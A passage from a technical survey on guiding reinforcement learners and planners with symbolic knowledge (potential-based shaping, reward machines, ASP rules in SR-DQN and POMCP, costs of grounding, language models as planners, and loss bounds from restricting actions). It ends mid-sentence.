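The value of every action in a state drops by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. A nonzero potential in a terminal state would break this guarantee, because it would reward the agent for ending the episode in a particular place or at a particular time. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward has this guarantee without further assumptions about the MDP.

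The potential doesn't have to be accurate. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them, if the second learner starts with the potentials as its action values. A potential is therefore a first guess about how good a state is, and a bad guess slows learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes the potentials from a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving them during training.

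Other bonuses have no such protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards written by a language model and notes that a bonus given at every step can make the agent prolong the episode.

Advice about actions, such as "ask for help here", needs a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ that differs between the actions in a state. Shaping subtracts this potential from the learned values, which can change the order of the actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it chooses an action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews another solution, which is to reduce the extra reward to zero during training.

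### A plan as a potential

Grzes and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the potential from a symbolic plan. Their agent must collect six flags in a maze of 13 by 18 squares, with seven rooms and halls, and bring them to the exit. The episode ends at the exit with a reward proportional to the number of flags brought there, so an agent that takes only the nearest flag and leaves still earns some reward.

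The rules are in STRIPS, an early planning language from which PDDL descends. They contain the connections between rooms, the room of each flag, and two actions, `MOVE` and `TAKE`. The planner returns a plan with 16 actions, which begins like this:

| Potential | Symbolic state |
|---|---|
| 0 | in hall A |
| 1 | in hall B |
| 2 | in room C |
| 3 | in room C, with flag C |
| 4 | in room E, with flag C |

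The potential of a low-level state is the step at which its symbolic state occurs in the plan. A state outside the plan takes the potential of the last plan state the agent visited, so leaving the plan brings no immediate loss. The potential of such a state can therefore change over time, but Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, point out that the guarantee still holds if the agent subtracts the same value on leaving a state that it added on entering it.

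In 10 runs with SARSA, the agent without extra reward never learned to collect more than one flag. Only the agents whose potential included the plan learned to collect all six, though not in every run. DynaQ, which also learns a model of the environment and uses it to make additional updates, collected 5.4 flags on average without extra reward and all six in every run with the plan.

Grzes and Kudenko also solved the symbolic problem as an MDP and used the value of each symbolic state as its potential. This gives the agent a good direction from every state, but with SARSA the method did worse than simpler ones. In one run, the agent visited 202 symbolic states, compared with 106 for the agent with the plan. Grzes and Kudenko think the agent tried many promising routes without learning any of them well, so it settled on the short route with few flags.

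### Reward machines

In the maze, the reward at the exit depends on what the agent has collected on the way. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to write down such rewards. A reward machine is a state machine that reads events, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine", and determines the reward. For the task of bringing coffee to an office without breaking any decorations, it has two states besides the final ones:

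- **$u_0$, no coffee yet.** Reaching the coffee leads to $u_1$. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with reward 0.
- **$u_1$, carrying coffee.** Reaching the office ends the episode with reward 1. Stepping on a decoration ends it with reward 0.

The learner receives the machine's state along with the state of the environment, so the combined problem is an ordinary MDP. The longer article by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, *Reward Machines* (2020), uses the machine to learn from each step several times. If the agent reaches the office without coffee, the step earns nothing in $u_0$. But the machine shows that the same step would have earned 1 in $u_1$, so the learner updates its values for $u_1$ too. When it later finds the coffee, it already knows the way to the office. With a table of values, this method converges to the best policy.

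A potential can also be computed from the machine. The system treats each transition as an action that always succeeds and computes the value of each machine state by value iteration. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $u_1$ has the value 1 and $u_0$ has 0.9. The potentials are the negatives of these values, which gives an extra reward of 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it.

Breaking a decoration before getting the coffee also earns an extra 0.9, because the episode ends in a state with potential 0. This doesn't give the agent an incentive to break things, because wandering around forever without coffee earns the same total, 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. An agent that delivers the coffee after 20 steps collects more, 0.9 + 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or about 1.04.

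In two grid worlds, the extra reward helped both plain Q-learning and the method that reuses each step. In a world with continuous positions and ten tasks, it made every method worse. Reusing experience helped more reliably. With it, a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points learned to complete nine laps on average, whereas the plain learner was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

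People usually write the machines by hand, but a system can also learn them as ASP rules. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns them with ILASP, a program that finds rules from examples. *FORM* (2025) uses ILASP to learn machines in first-order logic, whose rules can refer to objects in general.

### SR-DQN: rules that weight the choice

Veronese and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the agent chooses. Their system, SR-DQN, combines a deep Q-network with ASP rules that come from smaller versions of the task. In the DoorKey problem, two of the three rules are:

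```
pickup(X) :- key(X), samecolor(X,Y), door(Y), notcarrying.
goto(X)   :- goal(X), unlocked.
```

The third advises opening a locked door with the matching key. The designer sets a confidence value $\rho$ between 0 and 1 for the rules, and training proceeds as follows:

1. The state mapping translates the agent's view into facts, such as `notcarrying`.
2. The ASP solver combines the facts with the rules and returns the advised actions.
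3. With probability $\varepsilon$, the agent explores. Each advised action gets the weight $\rho$ and every other action the weight $1-\rho$, and the system scales the weights to sum to 1. If the rules advise nothing, all actions are equally likely.
4. Otherwise, the agent multiplies the estimated value of each action by $1+\varepsilon w$, where $w$ is the action's weight, and takes the action with the highest result.
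5. The network learns from the step with the usual update, and $\varepsilon$ falls after each episode until it reaches a minimum.

Suppose the agent stands in front of the right key and explores with confidence $\rho = 0.8$ in the rules. It has five actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up and open. The rules advise only `pickup`, so `pickup` has weight 0.8 and the other four actions have weight 0.2 each, for a total of 1.6. The probability of picking up the key is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, and each other action has probability 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. Without rules, every action would have probability 0.2. A confidence of 0.8 thus makes an advised action four times as likely as each action the rules don't advise, but the agent doesn't necessarily follow the advice 80% of the time.

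Step 4 is similar, except that the learned values also count. Veronese and colleagues do not specify whether the weights there are the scaled ones. With 0.8 and 0.2, and positive values, the advice works like this:

| $\varepsilon$ | Factor for advised actions | Factor for other actions | An advised action wins if its value is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.48 | 1.12 | 76% of the best other value |
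| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 85% of the best other value |
| 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 97% of the best other value |

The rules' influence fades but doesn't disappear. In DoorKey, $\varepsilon$ stops falling at 0.3 after 30% of the episodes, so an advised action keeps a considerable advantage until the end of training. In the other test problem, $\varepsilon$ stops at 0.05. The factors affect only the agent's choices. Because Q-learning is off-policy, the network still learns the unscaled values, although Veronese and colleagues do not prove that training converges.

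Multiplying by a factor above 1 favours an advised action only if its value is positive. In the first section's closed-door example, rewards are minus the time spent, and at $p = 0.6$ asking for help and taking the detour both have the value −60. If a rule advises asking and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the value of asking becomes −74.4 and that of the detour −63.6, so the advice makes the robot take the detour. The tests avoid this problem because their rewards are never negative. Where rewards can be negative, a designer could add a bonus to the value instead of multiplying it.

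### Results in OfficeWorld and DoorKey

OfficeWorld is a 9 by 12 grid with coffee, mail, an office and decorations that end the episode if the agent steps on them. Veronese and colleagues reused rules from simpler tasks in harder ones. They used rules learned for delivering coffee to deliver both coffee and mail, and rules learned for visiting rooms A and B to visit A, B and C. The rules were incomplete for the harder tasks. For example, the office rule advises going to the office as soon as the agent has the coffee, even if it has not yet collected the mail.

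They compared SR-DQN with a plain deep Q-network and with a network that used reward machines, running each method with five random seeds and setting $\rho$ to 0.8. SR-DQN had the highest average return in both OfficeWorld tasks. The network with reward machines learned more slowly, ended with a lower return and varied more between seeds.

The DoorKey rules came from a 5 by 5 grid with one key. The agent sees only the 7 by 7 squares in front of it, and in the harder versions it has to choose the key that matches the door:

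| Map | Keys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 1 | All three methods did about equally well |
| 8 × 8 | 2 or 4 | SR-DQN was clearly best, with more than twice the average return of the plain network |
| 16 × 16 | 1 or 2 | Only SR-DQN reached an acceptable return |
| 16 × 16 | 4 | All methods, including SR-DQN, had similarly low returns |

Veronese and colleagues tuned the plain network on the easy tasks and kept the same settings for the hard ones. This matches their aim of avoiding new tuning for each task, but tuning it on the hard tasks might have narrowed the gap. The rules added at most about 5% to the training time.

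Further tests used the 8 by 8 map with four keys. Rescaling the values alone worked almost as well as the full system, while weighted exploration alone helped less but gave the fastest start. Results were worse with $\rho$ at 0.5 or below and with $\rho$ close to 1. At exactly 0.5, all actions have the same weight and the rules have no effect. Lowering $\varepsilon$ faster and further also reduced performance, but $\varepsilon$ controls both the amount of exploration and the strength of the advice, so a change in either or both could have caused the drop.

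### Learned rules that guide a tree search

A low-level planner with a model of a POMDP can use the same kind of advice. POMCP, a widely used planner, simulates many possible futures from the current belief before each action and stores them in a tree. To decide which action $a$ to simulate next after a history $h$, it picks the one with the highest score

$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

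where $V(ha)$ is the average return of the action so far, $N$ counts simulations, and the constant $c$ controls exploration. Suppose that after 100 simulations, one action has an average of 5 from 80 simulations and another has an average of 4 from 5 simulations. With $c = 2$, their scores are about 5.5 and 5.9, so POMCP tries the second action again. With many actions, or with rewards that are many steps away, it needs too many simulations to find good choices.

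Earlier users of POMCP wrote hints for each problem by hand. Meli, Castellini and Farinelli learn the hints from recorded runs of a planner that had none, in *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (2024). Their method extends the one in *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023).

One test problem is rocksample, in which an agent moves on a grid with rocks in known positions. Sampling a rock earns 10 if it is valuable and −10 if it is worthless. The agent can check one rock per step with a sensor that is less accurate from far away. With 11 rocks, the agent has 17 actions.

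ILASP needs background knowledge, a set of allowed rules, and examples. Each example consists of the facts that held at one step, the action that the agent took, and the actions it did not take. Meli and colleagues illustrate this with a 2 by 2 grid and two rocks:

| Step | Rock 1: chance of being valuable, distance | Rock 2: chance of being valuable, distance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 1 | 50%, 2 | check rock 1 |
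| 2 | 80%, 1 | 50%, 2 | go north |
| 3 | 80%, 0 | 50%, 1 | sample rock 1 |

ILASP looks for the shortest rules that explain the examples. The rule "sample a rock if its chance of being valuable is above 60%" fits step 3 but also advises sampling at step 2, when the agent is not yet at the rock. The shortest rule for sampling that fits all three steps is

```
sample(R) :- dist(R,D), D < 1.
```

This rule applies whether or not the rock is valuable. ILASP adds a condition about the value only if the examples include a step at which the agent stood at a poor rock and did not sample it, so the quality of the advice depends on how varied the recorded runs are. ILASP also outputs the number of examples its rules do not explain, which Meli and colleagues use to set the confidence in the rules.

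POMCP then draws advised actions with a higher probability, both inside the tree and in the simulations beyond it, but it can still draw any other action. DESPOT, another planner, relies more on the rules. It estimates the minimum value of a belief by simulating a fixed default policy, which Meli and colleagues set to take the action that the rules make most probable.

The second test problem, pocman, is a version of *Pac-Man* in which the agent perceives only what is within two squares. It has about 10<sup>56</sup> states, and a game can last up to about 85 steps. ILASP needed fewer than 1,000 recorded runs and a few minutes to learn the rules. They gave better results than neural networks and similar results to the best hand-written hints, with less computing time. ILASP learned the rules from small maps, but they also worked with larger maps, more rocks and more aggressive ghosts.

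*Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* learns rules that advise keeping the same action for several steps. One piece of advice can then guide the search over all those steps, which significantly reduced the time for each decision.

### When the advice is wrong

With potential-based rewards, wrong advice leaves the best policy unchanged, but the learner may not find that policy in any practical amount of time. Grzes and Kudenko tested four kinds of error in the flag maze:

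| Error in the plan | SARSA | DynaQ |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a door between two rooms | Found the door and used it | Similar |
| Uses a door that does not exist | Learning failed | Close to the best result |
| Leaves out one flag | No better than the plan | Better than the plan |
| Collects the flags in a poor order | No better than the plan | Better than the plan only when the potential also counted flags |

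A door missing from the plan does little harm because the shortcut through it skips several steps of the plan. Moving from potential 6 to potential 9 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91 in a single move. If the plan includes a door that does not exist, the potential stops rising in front of it, and the agent has to find the way around without guidance.

Efthymiadis and colleagues gave the planner between one and eight flags that were not in the maze. The potential then rose along the plan only as far as the room of a missing flag. The agent performed below its best throughout 50,000 episodes. When the system checked for missing flags and removed them from the plan, the agent took a few hundred episodes to do as well as it did with a correct plan.

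In SR-DQN, wrong advice mainly makes useful discoveries rarer. Suppose the agent has to make eight particular exploratory moves in a row, with five actions available and one of them advised each time. With $\rho = 0.8$, the sequence is about 1,500 times as likely as under random exploration if the advice is right at every step, and about 43 times less likely if it is wrong at every step. With $\rho = 0.95$ and advice that is wrong at every step, the sequence is about 200,000 times less likely, which may explain why confidence near 1 worked badly. Once the agent has found the better route, its learned values can outweigh the advice, unless the advised action is almost as good. At the end of training in DoorKey, the agent would still choose an advised action worth 90% as much as the best one.

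A tree search doesn't learn from one decision to the next, so wrong rules make POMCP spend simulations on poor actions before every step. It can recover only if enough simulations remain to try the other actions. Meli and colleagues expect POMCP to tolerate bad rules better than the other planners. In DESPOT, a poor default policy makes the lower bound on the value too low, so the search takes longer to narrow down the best action.

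The learner cannot override a wrong reward machine, because the machine defines the reward. If the designer leaves out the decorations, the best policy under the machine is the shortest route to the office, even if it goes through them, and reusing experience only helps the agent learn that policy faster.

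## What the restriction saves and what the reasoning costs

In every system described so far, the rules leave a low-level planner with fewer states and actions to consider, or a learner with fewer to try. But a person has to write the rules as a logic program, and the computer has to ground and solve it, sometimes thousands of times.

### Fewer states to plan over

A problem with $m$ fluents that each have $k$ possible values has up to $k^m$ states. If only a fraction $b$ of the fluents matters for the task, $k^{bm}$ states remain. For example, ten fluents with four values each give $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576 states, but if only three of the ten matter, 64 remain. Sridharan and colleagues use this formula to explain why REBA zooms in on one planned action at a time.

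The formula is only a rough guide, because laws rule out some combinations and zooming can also reduce the number of values each fluent can take. For example, in the building with nine rooms of four cells each, a robot has to grasp a book. The relevant fluents are the robot's cell, the book's cell and whether the robot holds the book, and zooming to one room removes none of them. The number of states still falls from 1,332 to 20, because each position has four possible values instead of 36.

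For a POMDP, fewer states also make each step of the computation cheaper. A point-based solver, the approximate kind that REBA uses, computes values only for a sample of beliefs. One round of updates over this sample is called a backup, and its cost grows in proportion to

$$|A|\,|O|\,|V|\,|S|^2 + |B|\,|A|\,|S|\,|O|$$

Here $|A|$, $|O|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions, observations and states, $|B|$ is the number of sampled beliefs, and $|V|$ is the number of linear functions that represent the values. For an exact solver, $|A|\,|S|\,|V|^{|O|}$ replaces the term containing $|B|$. Zooming shrinks $|S|$, which is squared in the larger term, and also $|A|$, because the robot no longer needs actions for moving to or testing cells in other rooms. The user chooses $|B|$, which mainly determines $|V|$.

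The table applies the formula to the nine-room building. It counts actions and observations as in REBA's two-cell example, adds the terminal state, and assumes 100 beliefs and 100 functions.

| | One room | Whole building |
|---|---|---|
| States | 21 | 1,333 |
| Actions | 15 | 111 |
| Observations | 7 | 7 |
| Operations per backup | 4.9 million | 138 billion |

By this count, zooming reduces the computation in a backup by a factor of about 28,000. But the count includes every pair of states, and a robot can move only to neighbouring cells. If the solver skips impossible transitions, the factor drops to about 470. REBA also has to solve a POMDP for every planned action, though the textbook errand needs only four actions.

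For the exact solver, the term containing $|V|^{|O|}$ comes to about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations even in the single room, so zooming alone would not have made exact solutions practical.

The formula does not apply to POMCP, the tree search from the previous section, because POMCP simulates individual futures without going through all the states. In 2019, Sridharan and colleagues argued that nobody had yet shown POMCP to scale when both movement and sensing are unreliable. Today, a planner of this kind is the baseline that a system like REBA would have to beat.

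### Fewer actions to try

How much experience a learner needs also depends on the size of the problem. Azar, Munos and Kappen proved a standard bound in 2013 for learners that keep a table of values. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner can sample any action in any state whenever it likes. To estimate all $N$ action values to within $\eta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at most about

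$$\frac{c\,N}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\eta^2}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

samples, where $c$ is a constant. In the worst case, no method can do much better.

In DARLING's 20 by 20 grid, the partial policy reduced the number of state-action pairs from 1,526 to 106, about 14 times fewer. The bound falls by the same factor, or by about 19 with the logarithm included and $\delta = 0.05$. These factors are calculated from the bound, not measured. DARLING's learner could not sample states at will, used no discounting, and in most runs shared values between neighbouring squares.

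The actual saving could be larger or smaller. Random exploration rarely completes a long sequence of specific moves, so a plain learner may need far more trials than the bound suggests, which would make the saving larger. But the learner's state also included whether the door was open, closed or unknown, and whenever the agent found the door closed, the solver produced new plans that added state-action pairs to the original 106.

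Leonetti and colleagues describe the limit on plan length as a trade-off. A higher limit makes it more likely that the plans include the best route, but it increases both planning time and the number of samples the learner needs.

### Grounding and solving

Grounding is often the part of the reasoning that takes the most computation. A rule with $v$ variables that can each take $n$ values has up to $n^v$ ground instances, so four variables over 50 constants give up to 6.25 million. If the rule has five conditions, checking all five for every instance takes about 31 million operations.

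How the modeler writes a rule matters as much as how large the problem is. The program for DARLING's grid contains a rule that an agent in one column is not in any square of another column. In a slightly different notation, it looks like this:

```
-at(C1,R1,T) :- at(C2,R2,T), column(C1),
                row(R1), C1 != C2.
```

With 20 rows and 20 columns, the rule for columns has up to 152,000 instances for each time step `T`, and a matching rule for rows doubles that to 304,000. If the program stored the row and the column as separate fluents, two rules with 380 instances each could replace them. These counts are upper limits, because a solver such as clingo leaves out instances that can never apply, such as those for squares the agent cannot have reached yet. When clingo searches for longer plans, it also keeps what it grounded for shorter ones.

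Solving comes after grounding and can take time exponential in the number of ground atoms. Sridharan and colleagues point out that in many modern solvers the base of the exponential is only slightly above 1. A thousand atoms would require about 10<sup>301</sup> steps with a base of 2, but only about 400 million with a base of 1.02.

Not every system needs such a search. The rules in SR-DQN derive advice directly from the current facts without choosing among alternatives, so reasoning time grows only linearly with the size of the ground program. Veronese and colleagues note that a system could also ground the rules once in advance, because they never change during training. In their tests, reasoning lengthened training by 1.3% to 5%. One run of 3 million steps took 84 minutes instead of 80, which is about 80 microseconds of reasoning per step. However, the rules were few and short, and the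 agent in the larger problem saw at most 49 squares at a time.

REBA runs the solver much more often to build a POMDP because it uses two programs for each state, one for physical actions and one for tests. The room with four cells needs 42 programs. The whole building would need 2,666, and each would be much larger. Zooming therefore reduces the computation needed for reasoning as well as for planning.

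### Listing every plan

DARLING needs all plans up to a certain length, and their number can grow exponentially. On an open grid, a goal five squares east and five squares north has 252 shortest plans. At ten squares in each direction there are 184,756, and at 20 there are about 138 billion.

Useless actions add many more plans for the solver to generate. When Leonetti and colleagues tested their plan filter, the agent had four colour-changing actions. If the goal is ten squares straight ahead and the limit is 15 actions, there are about 3 million ways to add exactly five colour changes to the single shortest plan. The filter would discard them all, but the solver has to generate them first. In that experiment, the shortest plans had between 1 and 44 actions, and the researchers stopped the solver after five minutes because some problems had too many plans to list.

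Filtering takes comparatively little time. For $P$ plans with lengths between $l$ and $L$, its worst-case running time grows in proportion to $P(L-l)^2 L \log P$, so doubling the number of plans slightly more than doubles the time.

When the 10-second limit cut the office robot's planning short, the missing plans were mostly longer ones, because the solver returns shorter plans first. The designer could not choose which plans were left out. A longer plan can be the fastest to carry out, as in the simulated building. Leonetti and colleagues suggest asking the solver for plans that differ from each other as much as possible, but they did not test this.

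Ten seconds of planning matters little on a robot that waits up to 60 seconds for someone to answer a question. In SR-DQN's training runs, the computer processed about 600 steps per second, so ten seconds of planning would take as long as 6,000 steps of experience. The faster the simulator, the more experience a system must save to make up for the time it spends reasoning.

In robot manipulation, a planner also has to check whether the arm can reach each object without a collision. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), classical systems may alternate between symbolic planning and motion planning for minutes before finding a plan for a complex task.

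### Writing the model

The general part of an ASP planner is short. Son and colleagues count ten rules and one constraint for a basic planner, which might take thousands of lines in an ordinary programming language. Most of the work goes into the specific domain. For the office robots, someone had to write the action laws and defaults, list who works in which room, and build the software that translates coordinates into fluents. REBA's designer also has to divide rooms into cells, connect the two levels, and arrange the trials that measure the probabilities.

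The experiments described so far count samples, actions and seconds, but not the hours people spent on the rules. The same rules can serve many tasks, however, so the hours per task fall as the robot takes on more tasks in the same building. Leonetti and colleagues' robot used the same rules for navigation and for finding two different people, whereas each set of learned values applied to only one task.

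Language models can take over part of this work. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six translated more than 92% of the goals into PDDL correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Even that model got about one goal in 25 wrong, and a planner would then pursue the wrong goal. The test covered only goals, so someone still had to describe the game's objects and actions, which is usually the larger job.

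### Learners without prior knowledge

In most experiments so far, the baseline learner starts with no knowledge of the task. DARLING's plain learner had to find walls that the ASP rules already listed. Similarly, in *Learning from Less* (2025), a symbolic planner provides extra rewards, and the baselines are the standard algorithms PPO and A2C without those rewards. These comparisons measure the combined value of the knowledge and the method. To separate the two, a researcher could give the plain learner the same knowledge in a simpler form, such as starting values based on the distance to the goal.

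A stronger learner can also get much of the plan's benefit without using a plan. In Grzes and Kudenko's flag maze, SARSA depended on the plan, but DynaQ, which learns a model of the environment, came close to the best result without the plan.

DreamerV3 is a modern learner that trains on experience generated by its own learned model. In *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), it learned from fewer samples than PPO and TD3 on nearly all tasks, but took 5.3 times as long to train as PPO for the same number of steps. None of the three could solve the tasks that needed long-term planning, such as assembling a solar panel. The benchmark did not include a symbolic planner. The ASP systems in this field have mostly been tested against Q-learning, SARSA, deep Q-networks and PPO, so their advantage over a learner like DreamerV3 is unknown. An advantage is most likely to appear on long tasks, where DreamerV3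 also fails.

### Pretrained robot policies

Many robots now start from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements and already has a great deal of prior knowledge from large sets of demonstrations. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added a symbolic layer that splits the instruction into steps and gives the policy the current step. Success rose from 71.2% to 76.5% on the LIBERO benchmark, from 45.4% to 51.8% on a variant the system had not trained on, and from 40% to 60% on a real robot. The symbolic plan accounts for only part of these gains, because the system also improved its policy through further practice.

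*SkipVLA* (2026) uses a classical planner in place of some of the network's steps. In three pick-and-place tasks with 20 trials each, this reduced the energy the robot's onboard computer used per trial by 52.4% with one pretrained policy and by 29.1% with another. These figures include only successful trials. The planner also improved success rates and speed. It saves computation while the robot works, whereas most hybrids reduce training.

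The results in *LADDER* (2026) are much less favourable to symbolic planning. This benchmark has 145 tasks in which a robot must move one to ten objects. A pretrained policy completed 85.4% of the tasks with one object, 26.9% of those with two and none of those with five. In TiPToP, one of the systems meant to prevent this decline, a model turns the instruction into symbolic goal conditions and a planner searches for the movements. It completed 9.4% of all tasks, no better than the pretrained policy alone, and found no plan for 50.9% of its subgoals. The best system, GPT-Policy, completed 62.0%. After every movement, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, uses a new image to choose the next movement.

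TiPToP carries out its plan without checking the result and does not learn, so its failure is weak evidence about systems like DARLING, which check results and learn. Its goal conditions may also have been too weak. On tasks with an intermediate stop, such as putting a carrot first on a plate and then on a towel, it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, while GPT-Policy succeeded in 71.7%. An ASP constraint or a temporal logic formula can express such a stop, which a condition on the final state cannot.

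*LADDER* also tested a pretrained policy that received the correct subgoals from the simulator, along with a signal when each was complete. Even with this help, it completed fewer than 30% of all tasks, mostly because it could not reliably pick up and place the objects, a problem that a better plan would not have solved. GPT-Policy's success requires a lot of time and money. The simulator pauses while a system computes, but people using a real robot would have to wait.

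### Language models as planners

A language model can also replace the symbolic planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested this on 360 new PDDL planning problems, some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best classical planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. With all names replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

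Results varied widely by problem type. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making problems, compared with 23 for the best planner, but only 16 of 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31. The planners usually needed seconds on a single processor core, while the language models ran on large clusters of graphics processors. Classical planners also remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

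For a hybrid that needs one valid plan at a time, a language model is now a serious alternative to an ASP solver if a separate program checks the plan. DARLING needs every plan up to a given length, and a shield has to cover every possible outcome. Corrêa and colleagues did not test language models on either task. Replacing the planner would not remove the modelling work, since the language models received the same hand-written PDDL descriptions as the planners.

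The two approaches can also work together. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model explores a simulated home, describes its starting state, and proposes actions for a tree search. PDDL rules exclude any action whose preconditions do not hold, much like an action mask. With these rules, models of 4 to 27 billion parameters clearly outperformed larger models that acted directly on images, and generated less text. But the rules supply preconditions and effects that a model acting on images has to work out for itself. As with DARLING's map of the walls, part of the advantage comes from this information rather than from the method that uses it.

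## When the restriction removes the best policy

A learner restricted to some of the actions can do no better than the best policy that uses only those actions. For DARLING, this is the best policy of the reduced MDP, and Leonetti and colleagues acknowledge that it may be worse than the best policy of the full MDP. They could not check whether it was worse on their office robot, because nobody had found the best policy for the full problem.

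*The Mechanism Matters* (2026) states that if every optimal policy passes through a particular state, and a mask removes the optimal action there, the best remaining policy is strictly worse. The potential-based rewards described earlier cannot cause this loss, because they leave the set of optimal policies unchanged.

An action is safe to remove if a better one remains. According to *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026), the replacement has to be better under every model that might be true. In the first section's example, asking for help is better than the detour if the request works with probability $p$ above 0.6. If the designer knows only that $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.9, both actions must stay. If the designer knows that $p$ is above 0.7, the detour can be removed.

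### How much the learner can lose

Suppose that in every state, the restriction keeps at least one action whose true value $Q^*$ is within $e$ of the best. Let $\pi$ be the policy that always takes such an action. Its loss in a state $s$ has two parts, one from the action it takes now and one from everything that follows:

$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s) = \big(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))\big) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\big(V^*(s')-V^\pi(s')\big)$$

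The first part is at most $e$. If $L$ is the largest loss in any state, the second part is at most $\gamma L$. So $L \leq e + \gamma L$, which gives

$$L \leq \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

The best policy of the reduced MDP is at least as good as $\pi$, so it loses no more than this. In a task with $H$ steps and no discounting, each step adds at most $e$ to the loss, so the total is at most $He$.

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $e = 0.5$, the loss is at most 10. In the first section's example, removing the asking action delays the delivery robot by 12.5 seconds at each closed door if $p$ is 0.8, so a round with ten closed doors takes up to 125 seconds longer.

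The bound overestimates the loss if people are helpful at only two of the ten doors and the detour is the best choice at the other eight. The robot then loses 25 seconds. *Learning Partial Policies to Speedup MDP Tree Search* (Pinto and Fern, 2017) uses an exact result, in which a policy's loss is the sum of the losses from its individual choices, averaged over the states that the policy itself visits. Large losses in states that the agent rarely reaches therefore add little to the total. If the average loss is at most $\Delta$ at each of $D$ steps, the total is at most $\Delta D$.

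Counting how often the best action is missing gives a weaker guarantee. Pinto and Fern show that if the partial policy lacks the best action with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most $\varepsilon D^2$. The bound is quadratic in $D$ because a single missing action can reduce the reward at every remaining step. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $D = 20$, the loss could reach 4 out of a maximum reward of 20, whereas an average loss of 0.01 per step would add up to only 0.2. To keep the loss small, it is therefore more important to keep at least one good action in every state that matters than to keep the best action everywhere.

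Rare failures also dominate when one set of actions has to serve many tasks. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025) considers a set that loses more than $\epsilon$ on at most a fraction $\sigma$ of the tasks. The average loss is then at most

$$\epsilon(1-\sigma) + \frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the first term is 0.475 and the second is 1, so the 5% of tasks that go badly can account for about two thirds of the loss.

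### DARLING's condition for keeping an action

All of these bounds use the true values, which a designer doesn't know before the learner has solved the problem. DARLING uses values from the symbolic model instead. Leonetti and colleagues express its restriction as a condition on each action:

$$q^*_m(o(s),a) \geq v^*_m(o(s)) - t(o(s))$$

Here $q^*_m$ and $v^*_m$ are the best action and state values in the model, $o(s)$ is the symbolic state, and $t$ is a threshold. In a model that counts only actions, $v^*_m$ is minus the length of the shortest plan. If DARLING accepts plans up to $\mu$ times that length, $t$ is $(\mu-1)$ times that length.

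In the 20 by 20 grid, the shortest plan has 10 moves, so $\mu = 1.5$ gives a threshold of 5 at the start. To keep the 28-move route around the eastern wall, $\mu$ would have to be at least 2.8.

The formula describes DARLING only approximately. Two squares before the goal, the shortest route has 2 moves, so the threshold is 1. A step east there leads to a route with 4 moves, so the formula would exclude that step. But a full plan that goes straight to this square and then steps east has 12 moves, so the merged plans include the step.

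The model can be wrong about costs and probabilities as long as its errors don't push a good action below the threshold. Suppose every value in the model is within $d$ of the true value, and let $V^*$ be the true value of the best action. That action has a model value of at least $V^* - d$, and no action has a model value above $V^* + d$. The best action is therefore at most $2d$ below the highest model value, so a threshold of $2d$ always keeps it. If the model's estimates are off by up to 20 seconds, the threshold has to be 40 seconds to guarantee this.

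With a threshold of zero, as in Ryan's system, only the actions that the model ranks highest remain. Their true values can be up to $2d$ below the best, so the loss can reach $2d/(1-\gamma)$. Leonetti and colleagues note that a model for such a system has to rank the best actions correctly in every state. In their simulated building, a model that counted actions failed to do this because the fastest route was not one of the shortest plans.

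### Replacing probabilities with optimism

DARLING's model has no probabilities. Leonetti and colleagues justify this with a theorem that for any stochastic model and threshold, there is a deterministic model and threshold that keep at least the same actions.

The deterministic model must be optimistic, meaning that it never underestimates an action. To build one, the designer picks a single outcome for each action. The value of an action is the average over its possible outcomes, so at least one outcome is as good as the average. If the designer picks such an outcome every time, no action's value falls. Let $\hat{q}^*$ and $\hat{v}^*$ be the values in the new model, and set the new threshold to

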